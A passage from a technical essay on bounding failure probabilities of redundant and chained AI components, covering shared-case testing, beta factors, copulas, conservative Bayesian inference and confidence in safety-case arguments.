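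Another limitation is that these experiments used ordinary code to combine the workers' results, and the researchers assumed this code never fails. If a language model chooses among the workers' answers instead, the analyst has to treat that model as another component and test it together with the others.

### What a few joint failures can show

For reliable components, the main difficulty is that joint failures are rare. Suppose that A and B are redundant checkers and a tester runs both on the same 300 cases. A fails on three of them, and B passes all three. B seems to catch whatever A misses. But if B failed on 63 per cent of the cases that A fails, it would still pass three in a row about one time in 20. The 95 per cent upper limit on B's failure rate given that A has failed is therefore

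1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 0.63.

To lower this limit to 0.10, the tester needs 29 cases in which A fails, and B must pass all of them. If A fails on 1 case in 100, finding those 29 takes about 2,900 cases.

Counting joint failures directly gives a tighter limit than multiplying this limit by a limit on A's failure rate. There were no joint failures in 300 cases, so the direct limit is 0.0099. With 97.5 per cent confidence for each limit, A fails on at most 0.029 of cases and B on at most 0.71 of those, which gives a joint failure rate of at most 0.020.

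When neither component fails, testing both on the same cases can be a poor use of tests. In the running example, it would raise the upper limit on the redundant pair's failure probability from 0.0050 to 0.0099 for the same number of runs. Shared cases become valuable when the components fail often enough to show that their failures do not coincide. If A and B each fail on 30 of 300 shared cases, but never on the same one, their separate failure counts only limit the pair's failure probability to about 0.13, while the count of joint failures limits it to 0.0099.

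A tester can also save most of the work on the second checker by running B only on the cases where A fails, since only those can produce a joint failure. To show that the pair fails on at most 1 case in 1,000, the tester needs 2,995 cases without a joint failure. If A fails on 1 per cent of them, B has to run about 30 times. The tester still has to score A's answers on all 2,995 cases, which takes the most effort.

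Series systems require the opposite kind of evidence, because overlap between component failures lowers their failure probability. To claim any benefit from overlap, the analyst needs a lower limit on the joint failure rate that is above zero, and the Clopper–Pearson limit is zero until a joint failure is observed. Li calculates that if two components fail together on 1 case in 1,000, a tester needs 2,995 cases for a 95 per cent chance of observing a joint failure. Li also proves that any valid method at 95 per cent confidence needs at least about 2,300 cases to have the same chance of detecting the overlap. Even then, one joint failure in 3,000 cases gives a lower limit of only 1.7 in 100,000, about a twentieth of the observed rate.

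Li tested these ideas on a two-stage AI system for detecting attacks on computer networks. The first stage classifies network traffic, and the second identifies the variant of an attack. Each stage outputs a set of possible answers, calibrated to leave out the true one at most 5 per cent of the time, so the system should miss a true answer in at most 10 per cent of cases. Li ran six open language models on two data sets, with about 3,500 test cases for one and 1,400 for the other.

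Counting the chain's failures directly gave an upper limit that was on average 13.7 per cent lower than the sum of the two stages' limits. Combining separate limits for the two stages and their overlap lowered the limit by only 0.6 per cent on average. The direct limit was the lower of the two in all 12 combinations of model and data set. With too few test cases, however, the direct count gave a higher limit than the sum. Li's results for three or more stages are mathematical and have not been tested in a similar way.

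An earlier version of the experiment also shows how a test can create joint failures unrelated to the models. In that version, the correct answer for the second stage was another name for the correct answer in the first, such as the official code for the same category of attack. Any mistake in the first stage therefore appeared again in the second. Li found this in all 20,958 cases examined, and the measured correlation was close to 1. When the second stage had its own task, the average correlation fell to 0.30. Using the original joint failure rate in a bound for a real chain would have greatly overstated the overlap between the two stages' failures, and so understated the chain's failure probability.

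## Fitting a model of the dependence

When nobody has run the components on the same cases, as in the running example, an analyst can still model how failures come to coincide and calculate the joint failure rate from that model.

The argument for fitting a model of the dependence is that engineers are rarely totally ignorant about it. The Fréchet bounds allow for checkers that always fail together as well as ones that never do. But an engineer usually knows whether two checkers run the same underlying model or read the same retrieved documents, and can often name the faults that would defeat both. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) concludes that anyone who relies on layers of defence has to ask which safety techniques share failure modes.

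Stating a model also lets others criticize it. Touzet and colleagues favor models whose assumptions an auditor can inspect and whose probabilities an assessor can update as evidence arrives. A critic has little to dispute in an interval computed without assumptions about the dependence, but can improve it only by taking more measurements.

### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers have long modeled common-cause failure with a single number, the beta factor β. It is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause shared with its partner. Suppose each of two components fails with probability *p*. The shared cause then strikes with probability β*p* and disables both. On all other cases the components fail independently, with probability *q* = (1 − β)*p*/(1 − β*p*). The joint failure rate is

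*j* = β*p* + (1 − β*p*)*q*²,

or roughly β*p* + (1 − β)²*p*² when failures are rare.

In the running example, each component's separate limit is 0.0122. With a β of 0.1, the shared cause contributes 0.00122 and independent failures that coincide add 0.00012, so the redundant pair fails on about 0.0013 of cases, just above the permitted 0.001. This is nine times the figure under independence and a ninth of the assumption-free limit.

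Nine tenths of the total comes from the shared cause. Adding a third checker exposed to the same cause would lower the joint rate only from 0.00134 to 0.00122. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws safety lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, makes the general point that a small common-cause term can dominate when the independent failure probabilities are small. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the beta factor to AI systems that audit other AI systems and prove that, under this model, no number of reviewers can push the rate below the shared term.

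The result also depends on how the analyst limits *p*. If A and B fail equally often, pooling their two clean records gives a limit of 0.0050. A β of 0.1 then gives a joint failure rate of 0.0005, which meets the requirement. The pair meets the requirement for any β up to about 0.07 with separate limits, or 0.20 with pooled ones. The tests leave open only whether β is below the applicable value.

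### Where beta values come from

For power plants, the values come from decades of records. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory search operators' failure reports for events with a shared cause and enter them in a database, following a procedure that the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, publishes. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, describe the estimates, which the laboratory and the regulator update every five years. They use a close relative of β called the alpha factor. In a group of *m* similar components, let *n*ₖ be the number of failure events that disabled exactly *k* of them. Then

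αₖ = *n*ₖ/(*n*₁ + … + *n*ₘ).

For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, α₂ in a group of two is 0.0107. Because each double event is two pump failures, about 2 per cent of a pump's failures are shared, so β is about 0.02.

Such values do not carry over well even from one kind of plant equipment to another. The analysts' starting estimates, made before they add data on a specific component, are two to three times higher than the generic ones for strainers and 40 to 70 per cent lower for pumps. The data are also becoming scarcer as plants become safer. The database recorded 164 common-cause events in 1997–2001 and 13 in 2017–2020. For digital control systems, the laboratory is still exploring whether operating experience can support any estimate.

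AI developers have no comparable database. A developer could estimate β for one pair by running both components on the same cases, but this would save no testing. The developer would need about 80 cases on which either component fails, with no joint failures among them, to show with 95 per cent confidence that β is below 0.07. If each component fails as often as its limit of 0.0122 allows, that takes about 3,400 shared cases. Counting joint failures directly would take only 2,995 cases, with no joint failures, to show that the system meets the requirement. A beta factor therefore reduces testing only if the developer can borrow it from similar systems, and AI components change too quickly for long records to accumulate.

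The values in use for AI are therefore assumptions. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe theirs as declared rather than estimated. They assign 0.90 to an auditor that shares the audited system's model and tools, 0.70 to one that runs a different version of the model with shared tools, and 0.46 to one from a different vendor. They assign 0.05 to a group of models from several vendors combined with a fixed, rule-based check. Applied to the running example, these values give the following joint failure rates:

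| β | Each component fails on 0.0122 of cases | Each component fails on 0.0050 of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0007 | 0.0003 |
| 0.10 | 0.0013 | 0.0005 |
| 0.46 | 0.0057 | 0.0023 |
| 0.70 | 0.0086 | 0.0035 |
| 0.90 | 0.0110 | 0.0045 |

0.05 is the top of the expected range for diverse programmable electronics in the international standard IEC 61508. Only 0.46 is based on AI measurements. In an earlier study, nine language models from seven families judged the same material and provided about as much information as two independent judges. Setting 9/(1 + 8ρ) equal to 2 gives a correlation ρ of 0.44 between any two judges. If each judge errs on 10 per cent of cases, a shared cause of error in 4.6 per cent of cases would produce this correlation, so β is 0.46.

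Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the judges were scoring text, not auditing, and that 4.6 per cent is the largest shared term consistent with the correlation. Other models fit the same error rate and correlation. If cases vary smoothly in difficulty, so that the chance of an error on each case follows a beta distribution, all nine judges err together on about 1 per cent of cases instead of 4.6.

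### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an event or quantity and arrows run to it from the nodes that directly affect it, called its parents. The joint probability is the product of one conditional probability for each node:

P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = P(*x*₁ | parents of *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | parents of *x*ₙ).

For two checkers, the simplest useful network has a node for whether the case is hard, with an arrow to each checker. Suppose 2 per cent of cases are hard, and each checker fails on half of the hard cases and on 0.2 per cent of the others. Each then fails on 0.012 of all cases, close to the limit in the running example. Both fail on 0.02 × 0.5² + 0.98 × 0.002² ≈ 0.005 of all cases. The beta-factor model is the special version of this network in which both checkers always fail on hard cases.

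This network needs five numbers: the share of hard cases, and each checker's failure rate on hard cases and on the rest. Testing the checkers separately gives only two constraints on these numbers, one from each checker's overall failure rate, so the remaining information has to come from judgment or from tests that label hard cases. A node with *k* yes-or-no parents needs 2ᵏ conditional probabilities, so the number required grows quickly as parents are added. Touzet and colleagues also warn that the arrows are a strong assumption and hard to validate.

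### The one-factor Gaussian copula

Sklar's theorem states that any joint distribution can be separated into its marginals and a copula, which describes all the dependence. The analyst can therefore keep the tested failure rates as the marginals and choose a copula to join them.

The one-factor Gaussian copula, a standard choice in reliability work, gives each component *i* a hidden score on every case,

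*X*ᵢ = λ*M* + √(1 − λ²) *E*ᵢ,

where *M* and the *E*ᵢ are independent, normally distributed quantities with mean 0 and variance 1. The factor *M* is common to all components and represents how easy the case is. Component *i* fails when its score falls below a threshold *t*ᵢ, set so that it fails with the right overall probability *p*ᵢ. Once *M* is fixed, the components fail independently, each with probability

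Φ((*t*ᵢ − λ*M*)/√(1 − λ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Multiplying these probabilities and averaging over *M* gives the joint failure rate.

The analyst has to supply the marginals and the loading λ, which runs from 0 for independence to 1 for failures that coincide as far as the marginals allow. The analyst can estimate λ from counts of joint failures in pairs alone, but must also accept the normal shape, which affects the results for rare failures. If the loading is 0.8 and components A and B each fail on 0.0122 of cases, B fails on 23 per cent of the cases that A fails. If each fails on only 0.001 of cases at the same loading, that share drops to 12 per cent. With a fixed β, the share would hardly fall below β however reliable the components became. A copula and a beta factor that give similar results for common failures can therefore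 give different results for rare ones, where there are few data for choosing between them.

### Why more data can make the error worse

Bhardwaj and colleagues raise the most serious objection to certifying a system with a fitted model. Suppose an analyst estimates the copula from single and pairwise pass rates, calculates the probability that all components pass, and bootstraps a 95 per cent lower limit on it. If the true joint distribution has a different shape from the fitted one, the analyst may have bounded the wrong quantity.

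Their example has three components, each of which passes on 0.6 of cases, while every pair passes together on 0.465. A one-factor Gaussian copula with a loading of 0.8 produces these rates. So does a rival distribution that they found by making the probability of three passes as low as the pairs allow:

| Outcome | Gaussian copula | Rival distribution |
|---|---|---|
| All three pass | 0.392 | 0.330 |
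| Exactly two pass | 0.219 | 0.404 |
| Exactly one passes | 0.185 | 0 |
| All three fail | 0.204 | 0.265 |

No amount of data on single components and pairs can distinguish the fitted copula from its rival. If the rival is true, the copula overstates the reliability of a series system by 0.062 and understates the failure rate of a fully redundant one by the same amount. For a two-out-of-three vote, it errs in the safe direction, predicting a failure rate of 0.389 when the true rate is 0.265.

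In the theorem, the lower limit equals the fitted model's answer minus a margin for sampling error. As the number of cases *n* grows, the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, but the gap between the model's answer and the truth does not shrink, because it comes from the shape of the model. Once the margin is much smaller than the gap, the limit almost always lies above the truth, so its coverage (the share of repeated tests in which the limit is correct) tends to zero.

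If a rate of 0.392 were counted directly, its margin would be about 0.051 with 250 cases and 0.018 with 2,000. The fitted model's margin is probably similar. Sampling error sometimes puts the limit below the true 0.330 with 250 cases, but rarely with 2,000.

Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated this with 200 repetitions at each sample size. As a control, they also drew data from the Gaussian copula itself, so that the fitted model had the right shape:

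| Cases | Coverage when the rival is true | Coverage when the copula is true |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 0.07 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.94 |

The control shows that the fitting and the bootstrap work, so the collapse must come from the wrong shape. An earlier version of the paper reported a collapse on data from the Gaussian copula, which cannot produce one, and the new version corrects this. The floor from the assumption-free linear program was valid in all 1,600 repetitions.

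The rival is a worst case, and real components may be much closer to the copula. A careful modeler could also have caught the error in this simulation, because all three components ran on the same cases. The copula predicts three passes on 0.392 of cases, while the observed rate is about 0.330, a discrepancy of two standard errors with 250 cases and nearly six with 2,000. But anyone with those data can count the three-way passes directly and does not need the copula. The model is most useful when nobody has run all the components together, which also makes this check impossible. The objection does not apply to a pair that has run on shared cases, because the pairwise rate is already the quantity of interest.

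### Using a range of models

Modelers can reply that they could vary the dependence and report how much the answer changes, instead of using a single fitted model to certify anything. Bhardwaj and colleagues accept this use. Their software reports the Gaussian floor as a diagnostic, since a large gap between it and the assumption-free floor suggests that measuring more joint outcomes would help.

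In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) analysed a system in which three language models read chemical-hazard statements from web pages and vote on the result. They put a beta factor into a Bayesian network and varied it from 0 to 1. With a voting program that never fails, this raised the upper estimate of the system's failure rate only from 0.061 to 0.071. With a voting program that fails on 5 per cent of cases, the estimate was 0.108 even with no shared cause.

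Varying the dependence factor across its full range does not cover every form of dependence, so the results do not show that dependence matters little here. The factor is a share of the strongest model's failure rate, and that model had no failures in 90 runs, so the shared term is always small. But two weaker models can outvote the strongest one. On the harder substances, which make up 80 per cent of assumed use, the upper estimates of these two models' failure rates are 0.13 and 0.44. If the first model failed only on cases where the second also failed, the vote would fail on about 0.10 of all cases, which is above the supposed maximum of 0.071.

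A broader remedy is to use a set of copulas and report the lowest and highest joint failure rates they give. Iskandar warns that a single joint model can give a "misleading impression of precision". In the running example, an assessor who is confident only that β lies between 0.05 and 0.5 gets a joint rate between 0.0007 and 0.0061 if each component's failure rate is at its separate limit, and that range includes the requirement of 0.001. Allowing every copula gives the Fréchet bounds again, so modelers and their critics disagree mainly about how many copulas the evidence can exclude.

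### Dependence in AI risk assessments

Several groups now want to apply probabilistic risk assessment, as used in nuclear power and aerospace, to AI. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers to model systemic risks, although *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) judges this practice to be at an early stage compared with other safety-critical industries. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events, and they recommend using Bayesian networks and copulas to model it.

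Perrier (2025) proposes dividing the route to harm into stages and linking them with a Markov chain, in which the probabilities at each stage depend on the outcome of the previous one. Copulas model further dependence. Where AI data are missing, Perrier uses "lookalike" distributions from other fields, which still requires an argument that failures in the other field coincide in the way AI failures do.

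Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) use broad bands of likelihood instead of precise probabilities, and list correlation among the processes that can amplify a risk along its path. Their basic formula multiplies the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability of harm if someone does. This product does not assume independence, because each factor is conditional on the step before, but it is correct only if the assessors estimate those conditional probabilities. An expert who estimates how often a safeguard fails in general, and not how often it fails against an attacker who has already got past the previous one, is treating the safeguards' failures as independent.

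## Conservative Bayesian bounds from partly stated beliefs

Fitting a copula or a Bayesian network requires a complete account of how failures are related. Reliability researchers at City, University of London, and their colleagues use a much less demanding method, which they call conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states one or two beliefs that he or she can defend, such as 90 per cent confidence that a component fails on at most 1 case in 2,000. The analyst then considers every prior distribution that agrees with those beliefs and reports the worst conclusion that any of them supports.

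### Why assessors need more than test data

By the rule of three, supporting a failure probability of 1 in a billion takes about three billion test cases without a failure. Regulators of aircraft and railways nevertheless accept claims of failure probabilities this low, relying on other evidence such as the quality of the design process, analysis of the code and the record of similar systems. The City researchers argue that anyone who relies on such evidence should say how much confidence it gives.

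The standard example is Sizewell B, a nuclear power station that Britain licensed in the early 1990s. Its software-based protection system was supposed to fail on at most 1 demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. After reviewing the whole plant, the regulators accepted a figure of 1 in 1,000, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup. Part of the reasoning seems to have been that experts were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, so 1 in 1,000 was cautious enough to treat as true. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues worked out when such reasoning is valid.

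### How doubt dominates a strong claim

Suppose an assessor has confidence 1 − *x* that a component's failure probability is at most *y*, and says nothing else. The worst distribution that fits this belief puts probability 1 − *x* on a failure probability of exactly *y*, and the remaining *x* on certain failure. The expected failure probability, which is also the assessor's probability that the component fails on its next case, is then

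(1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

This can never be smaller than the doubt *x*. To justify 1 in 1,000 as a safe figure, the assessor would need 99.91 per cent confidence in a figure of 1 in 10,000, which is far more than "fairly confident".

Certain failure may be too pessimistic an alternative. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, let the assessor name a ceiling *h* that the failure probability cannot exceed even if the main claim is wrong. The bound becomes (1 − *x*)*y* + *xh*. With 99 per cent confidence in 1 in a billion and a ceiling of 1 in 1,000, it is

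0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵.

The resulting bound is 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 per cent doubt. Strengthening the claim to 1 in a trillion would barely change the bound, whereas halving the doubt would roughly halve it. A developer in this position should therefore look for mistakes in the safety argument before trying to prove a lower failure rate.

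### What clean tests add

A component that always fails cannot pass a test, so clean results quickly rule out the worst alternative. After *n* clean cases, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues show that the worst prior still has two points, *y* and a higher value *z*. The expected failure probability is

[(1 − *x*)*y*(1 − *y*)^*n* + *xz*(1 − *z*)^*n*] / [(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)^*n* + *x*(1 − *z*)^*n*],

where the analyst picks the *z* that makes this as large as possible. With 99 per cent confidence in 1 in 2,000, the bound starts at 0.0105, and 50 clean cases are enough to lower it to 0.00057.

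For component A in the running example, the same formula gives these bounds:

| Confidence that A fails on at most 1 case in 2,000 | Bound before testing | Bound after 300 clean cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.0014 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.00063 |
| 99% | 0.0105 | 0.00051 |

A redundant pair can't fail more often than A, so these bounds also hold for the pair, as long as B's results give no reason to think A is less reliable. An assessor with at least 68 per cent confidence in the claim can conclude that the pair's expected failure probability is below the required 0.001, whatever the dependence between A and B. Without any stated belief, the lowest upper limit for the pair was 0.0050.

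However, the 0.0050 is a 95 per cent confidence limit, while the bounds in the table are expected values. If the requirement is 95 per cent confidence that A fails on at most 1 case in 1,000, the 300 clean cases hardly help, raising an assessor's guaranteed confidence from 90 per cent to 91. A clean run soon rules out high failure rates, which contribute most to the expected value, but it barely distinguishes a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 from one slightly above 1 in 1,000. Reaching 95 per cent takes about 1,500 clean cases, half the 2,995 that A needs when nobody states a belief.

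The bound on the expected value also never falls below *y*, however many tests the component passes, because the assessor has not said how likely the values below *y* are. One remedy is for the assessor to state a probability that the component has no faults. Even if this probability starts small, it approaches 1 as the component passes more tests. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues think experts will find this probability easier to estimate than a tiny failure rate, since they can cite a simple design and a formal proof of correctness.

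An assessor who leaves most of the prior unstated needs more tests to reach the same confidence. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider an assessor who wants 99 per cent probability that software will handle its next 46 demands. With a full uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough. If the assessor states only how much probability that prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, the assessor needs 46,861.

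### Doubts about whether the tests are independent

All these calculations assume that test outcomes are independent and identically distributed, meaning that every case has the same chance of failure and no outcome affects another. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt the independence. Their model has two unknowns: the failure probability *p*, and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another failure. The chance of *n* clean cases is

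(1 − *p*)(1 − (1 − λ)*p*/(1 − *p*))^(*n* − 1).

If λ equals *p*, the outcomes are independent and the probability of passing all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A larger λ makes failures and successes come in runs. If λ is 1, every outcome repeats the first one, so a component with a failure probability of 0.1 has a 90 per cent chance of passing every test, however many are run.

Salako and Zhao considered three assessors with different priors for the failure rate, each with a 5 per cent belief in positive correlation and a 5 per cent belief in negative correlation. As failure-free results accumulated, each assessor's guaranteed confidence in a rate of 1 in 10,000 rose, peaked and then fell towards zero, whereas under independence it rose towards certainty. Changing the belief in negative correlation made no visible difference, so the fall was due entirely to the belief in positive correlation.

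Even a small belief in positive correlation between tests can raise the bound greatly. A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), considers software that has passed 100,000 tests. If the tests are independent, the 99 per cent bound on its failure probability is 4.7 in 100,000. Allowing a 0.35 per cent probability of positive correlation raises the bound to 0.1, about 2,000 times as high.

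The same model can be applied to component A. Suppose an assessor begins with 90 per cent confidence that A fails on at most 1 case in 2,000. The guaranteed confidence that A fails on at most 1 case in 1,000 is then:

| Clean cases | Certain that tests are independent | 5% belief in positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 300 | 91% | 90% |
| 1,500 | 95% | 87% |
| 3,000 | 98% | 79% |
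| 10,000 | 99.9% | 11% |

Confidence falls because even a good component would be unlikely to pass 10,000 cases in a row. A component that fails independently on 1 case in 2,000 has less than a 1 per cent chance of doing so, while a worse component whose outcomes are perfectly correlated would almost always pass them all.

Perfect correlation can occur in practice, for example when a broken scorer marks every answer as a pass. Running more cases through that scorer would never reveal the fault, but planting known failures among them would. A tester who has done this can justify a much smaller belief in correlation.

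Salako and Zhao found two other situations in which confidence does not collapse. If the assessor's 90 per cent belief is that A is perfect, confidence in the table's last column would level off at about 95 per cent, because a perfect component also passes every test. A few isolated failures also prevent the collapse, because they show that the outcomes are not perfectly correlated. The guaranteed confidence in a component with some failures can therefore end up higher than in one with none, although reaching that level takes many more tests.

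### A component that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, showed how to bound a system's failure probability by a product without assuming that failures are independent. They consider a redundant pair, A and B. A is complex and certainly has faults, but B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail in its whole life.

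The pair fails only if A fails and B fails on the same case, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Whether B is perfect does not vary from case to case, so knowing it says nothing about whether A fails on a randomly chosen case. Hence

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

The inequality covers the worst dependence between failures because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. If A fails on 0.0099 of cases and B has a 10 per cent chance of being imperfect, the pair fails with probability at most 0.00099, which just meets the requirement in the running example. If we knew only that B rarely fails, the Fréchet bounds would not let us multiply its failure probability by A's.

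### Dependence between the assessor's beliefs

In practice the assessor knows neither number exactly. If both components were built from the same specification, an error in it would make A less reliable and B less likely to be perfect, so evidence against one is also evidence against the other. The expected product of the two numbers is then higher than the product of their expected values, as with the two valves that share one body of data.

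Littlewood and Rushby dealt with this by adding a probability *C* that something links the two beliefs, and assuming that the system fails in that case. Their bound is roughly *C* plus the product of the two expected values. The bound can never be lower than *C*, and assessors have little evidence for estimating *C*.

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, removed the need for *C*. Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent confident that A's failure probability is below 1 in 100,000, and 95 per cent confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 1 in 100. If both claims are true, the system's failure probability is below the product of the two bounds, 1 in 10 million. By the Bonferroni rule, the probability that at least one claim is false is at most the sum of the two doubts, 10 per cent. The assessor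 can therefore claim 1 in 10 million with 90 per cent confidence, however the two beliefs are related.

The expected failure probability is much harder to bound, because it depends on what happens when the claims are wrong:

| What the assessor states | Bound on the system's expected failure probability |
|---|---|
| The two claims above | 0.05 |
| Also certain ceilings of 0.001 for A and 0.1 for B | 0.00001 |
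| The two claims, and certainty that neither expected value exceeds its claim | 0.000002 |

Dependence between the beliefs accounts for only part of the 0.05. Even if the beliefs were independent, the two claims alone would give a bound of about 0.003, since each leaves a 5 per cent chance of something arbitrarily bad. In another example, Littlewood and Povyakalo gave the assessor a complete distribution for each number. The bound that allows for any dependence was then 3.75 in a million, compared with 2.26 in a million under independence. An assessor will usually gain more from saying more about how bad each component might be than from studying how the two beliefs are related.

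### Could an AI component be perfect?

A trained model is almost certainly not free of faults. Salako and Zhao say that nobody can expect fault-free software in a self-driving car, because it relies on imperfect machine learning for a complex task. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, go further and build imperfection into the assessor's beliefs about a classifier that monitors a car's driving. They cite a comparison of 16 pedestrian detectors on six data sets, in which every detector made errors. Their more basic reasons are that a classifier only approximates the function it is meant to learn, and that its data are finite and its sensors limited.

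*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) extended the argument to "quasi-perfect" components, which may have faults but hardly ever fail. This doesn't help much with a trained model, because the assessor would again have to justify claiming a tiny failure rate.

The better candidates are the ordinary programs around the model. A few lines of code that block any payment above a fixed limit could well be perfect, and engineers can prove such things. But they would be perfect only at enforcing the limit, and the system's requirement is usually broader, for example that no fraudulent payment goes through. If a share *u* of A's failures are of a kind that B was never designed to catch, the bound becomes

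P(A fails) × [*u* + (1 − *u*) × P(B is imperfect)].

With the figures above and *u* equal to 0.2, the bound rises from 0.00099 to 0.0028. The possibly perfect component is therefore most useful for AI systems whose dangerous actions someone can define exactly. For other systems, the assessor has to estimate *u*.

### Where the stated beliefs come from

The bound is calculated by taking the assessor's stated beliefs as given and assuming the worst case for everything left unstated. In the running example, the same 300 tests give a bound that meets the requirement if the assessor has 90 per cent confidence in A, but not if the assessor has only 50 per cent. Experts at Sizewell B could not agree on such a figure, and Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues admit that experts find it hard to give even one or two and are very poor at judging extreme probabilities.

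Salako and Muhammad list possible sources for the beliefs, including independent tests, reviews of the development process and experience with comparable systems. Formal interview methods, which US nuclear regulators have used, can let others inspect an expert's reasoning and can reduce some biases. These methods do not produce a single correct number, so Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation with every value someone could reasonably defend.

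The worst case also depends on which evidence the analyst enters. Salako and Muhammad show this with a classifier that passes about 900 billion cases and then fails once. An analyst who records only that a failure occurred concludes that about 10 billion more clean cases will restore 95 per cent confidence. One who also records whether the failure was a false alarm or a missed danger concludes that it will take about 10 trillion, so leaving out the type of failure makes the "conservative" answer 1,000 times too optimistic.

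### False confidence

*Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem*, by Balch, Martin and Ferson, raises a more basic objection to any method that describes a fixed but unknown quantity with a probability distribution. Whatever the true value, some false claim will receive at least 99 per cent probability in at least 95 per cent of repeated data sets. The same is true for any other pair of levels below 100 per cent.

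The proof uses a very narrow band around the true value. A smooth distribution assigns little probability to a band that narrow, so it assigns nearly all its probability to the false claim that the value lies outside it.

Such claims can matter in practice. Suppose two satellites collide if their centres pass within 20 metres of each other, and tracking errors have a standard deviation of 200 metres in each direction. The standard calculation then gives a collision probability of at most about 0.5 per cent, even if the estimated paths cross exactly. Two satellites on a collision course would therefore always appear at least 99.5 per cent safe, or at least 99.995 per cent safe if the errors were ten times as large. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) treats this effect, which satellite analysts call probability dilution, as a special case of false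 confidence. No single alarm threshold can correct it, because the same calculated probability means different things at different levels of tracking error.

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids part of this problem. It considers many priors and reports a range, so it can leave some probability assigned to neither a claim nor its opposite. After 300 cases without a failure, it puts the probability that A meets its requirement between 91 and 100 per cent. The width of that range reflects the prior beliefs that the assessor didn't state.

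A conservative Bayesian bound offers no protection against a stated belief that is wrong. If A really fails on 1 case in 200, it will still pass all 300 cases about 22 per cent of the time. After each such pass, the assessor will report at least 91 per cent confidence that A fails on at most 1 case in 1,000. The c-box limit of 0.0099 would be correct for this component, because it does not depend on the assessor's opinion.

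A Bayesian can reply that the 90 per cent is a judgment about components like A, and was never meant to hold for every possible failure rate. The judgment is sound if nine in ten of the components the assessor describes this way turn out to be as good as claimed. Checking this requires a record of past claims. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini want companies and regulators to study how often safety claims have been wrong, and by how much. Such a record would be hard to build for AI components because the models change so quickly.

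## The case against resting a safety decision on a computed interval

An upper limit on a failure probability is only one part of the case for deploying a system. Someone also has to judge whether the test cases resemble actual use, whether the scorer catches failures, and whether the list of components is complete. A safety case sets out all of these judgments by breaking a main claim, such as "this system is safe enough to deploy", into smaller and smaller claims until each one rests on evidence.

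An assessor can attach a probability to each piece of evidence and use these to calculate a probability for the main claim. Several researchers who have studied this method advise against basing a decision on the result.

### Adding up doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, revise a method that they had once recommended themselves. Assurance 2.0 is their procedure for building and checking safety cases. Confidence in a claim is the assessor's subjective probability that it is true, and doubt is 1 minus confidence. Under the old method, the doubt in a claim was at most the sum of the doubts in its subclaims:

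doubt(claim) ≤ min(1, doubt₁ + … + doubtₙ).

This is the Fréchet bound for a series system, with doubts in place of failure probabilities. It holds however the doubts are related, but it soon becomes useless as their number grows. If a safety case relies on 100 pieces of evidence and the assessor has 99 per cent confidence in each, the guaranteed confidence in the main claim is zero. Multiplying the confidences, which Bloomfield and Rushby used for independent claims, gives 37 per cent.

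They no longer recommend either calculation for general use, because confidence in the main claim is always very low and hardly depends on the shape of the argument. Suppose testing gives an assessor 95 per cent confidence that a program contains no unreachable code. A colleague then adds a static analysis, which examines the code without running it and would justify 90 per cent confidence alone. The old method adds the doubts of 5 and 10 per cent, so confidence falls to 85 per cent although the evidence has improved. The sum is the most that the chance of an error in at least one of the two analyses could be, but the program is free of unreachable code if either analysis is right.

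SRI's *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides about software for Assurance 2.0, rules out using the older method's total doubt for overall decisions. Assessors were meant to use it to find weak parts of an argument and to compare arguments.

### A rule for each kind of argument

In the new method, assessors first decide whether the argument is logically sound and search for reasons why it might fail. They calculate confidence only if it passes this review, and the rule depends on how the subclaims support the claim above them:

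- Diverse subclaims support the same claim in different ways, so the assessor multiplies the doubts.
- Partitioned subclaims each cover a separate part of the problem, such as one hazard. The assessor averages the confidences, weighted by each part's share of the risk.
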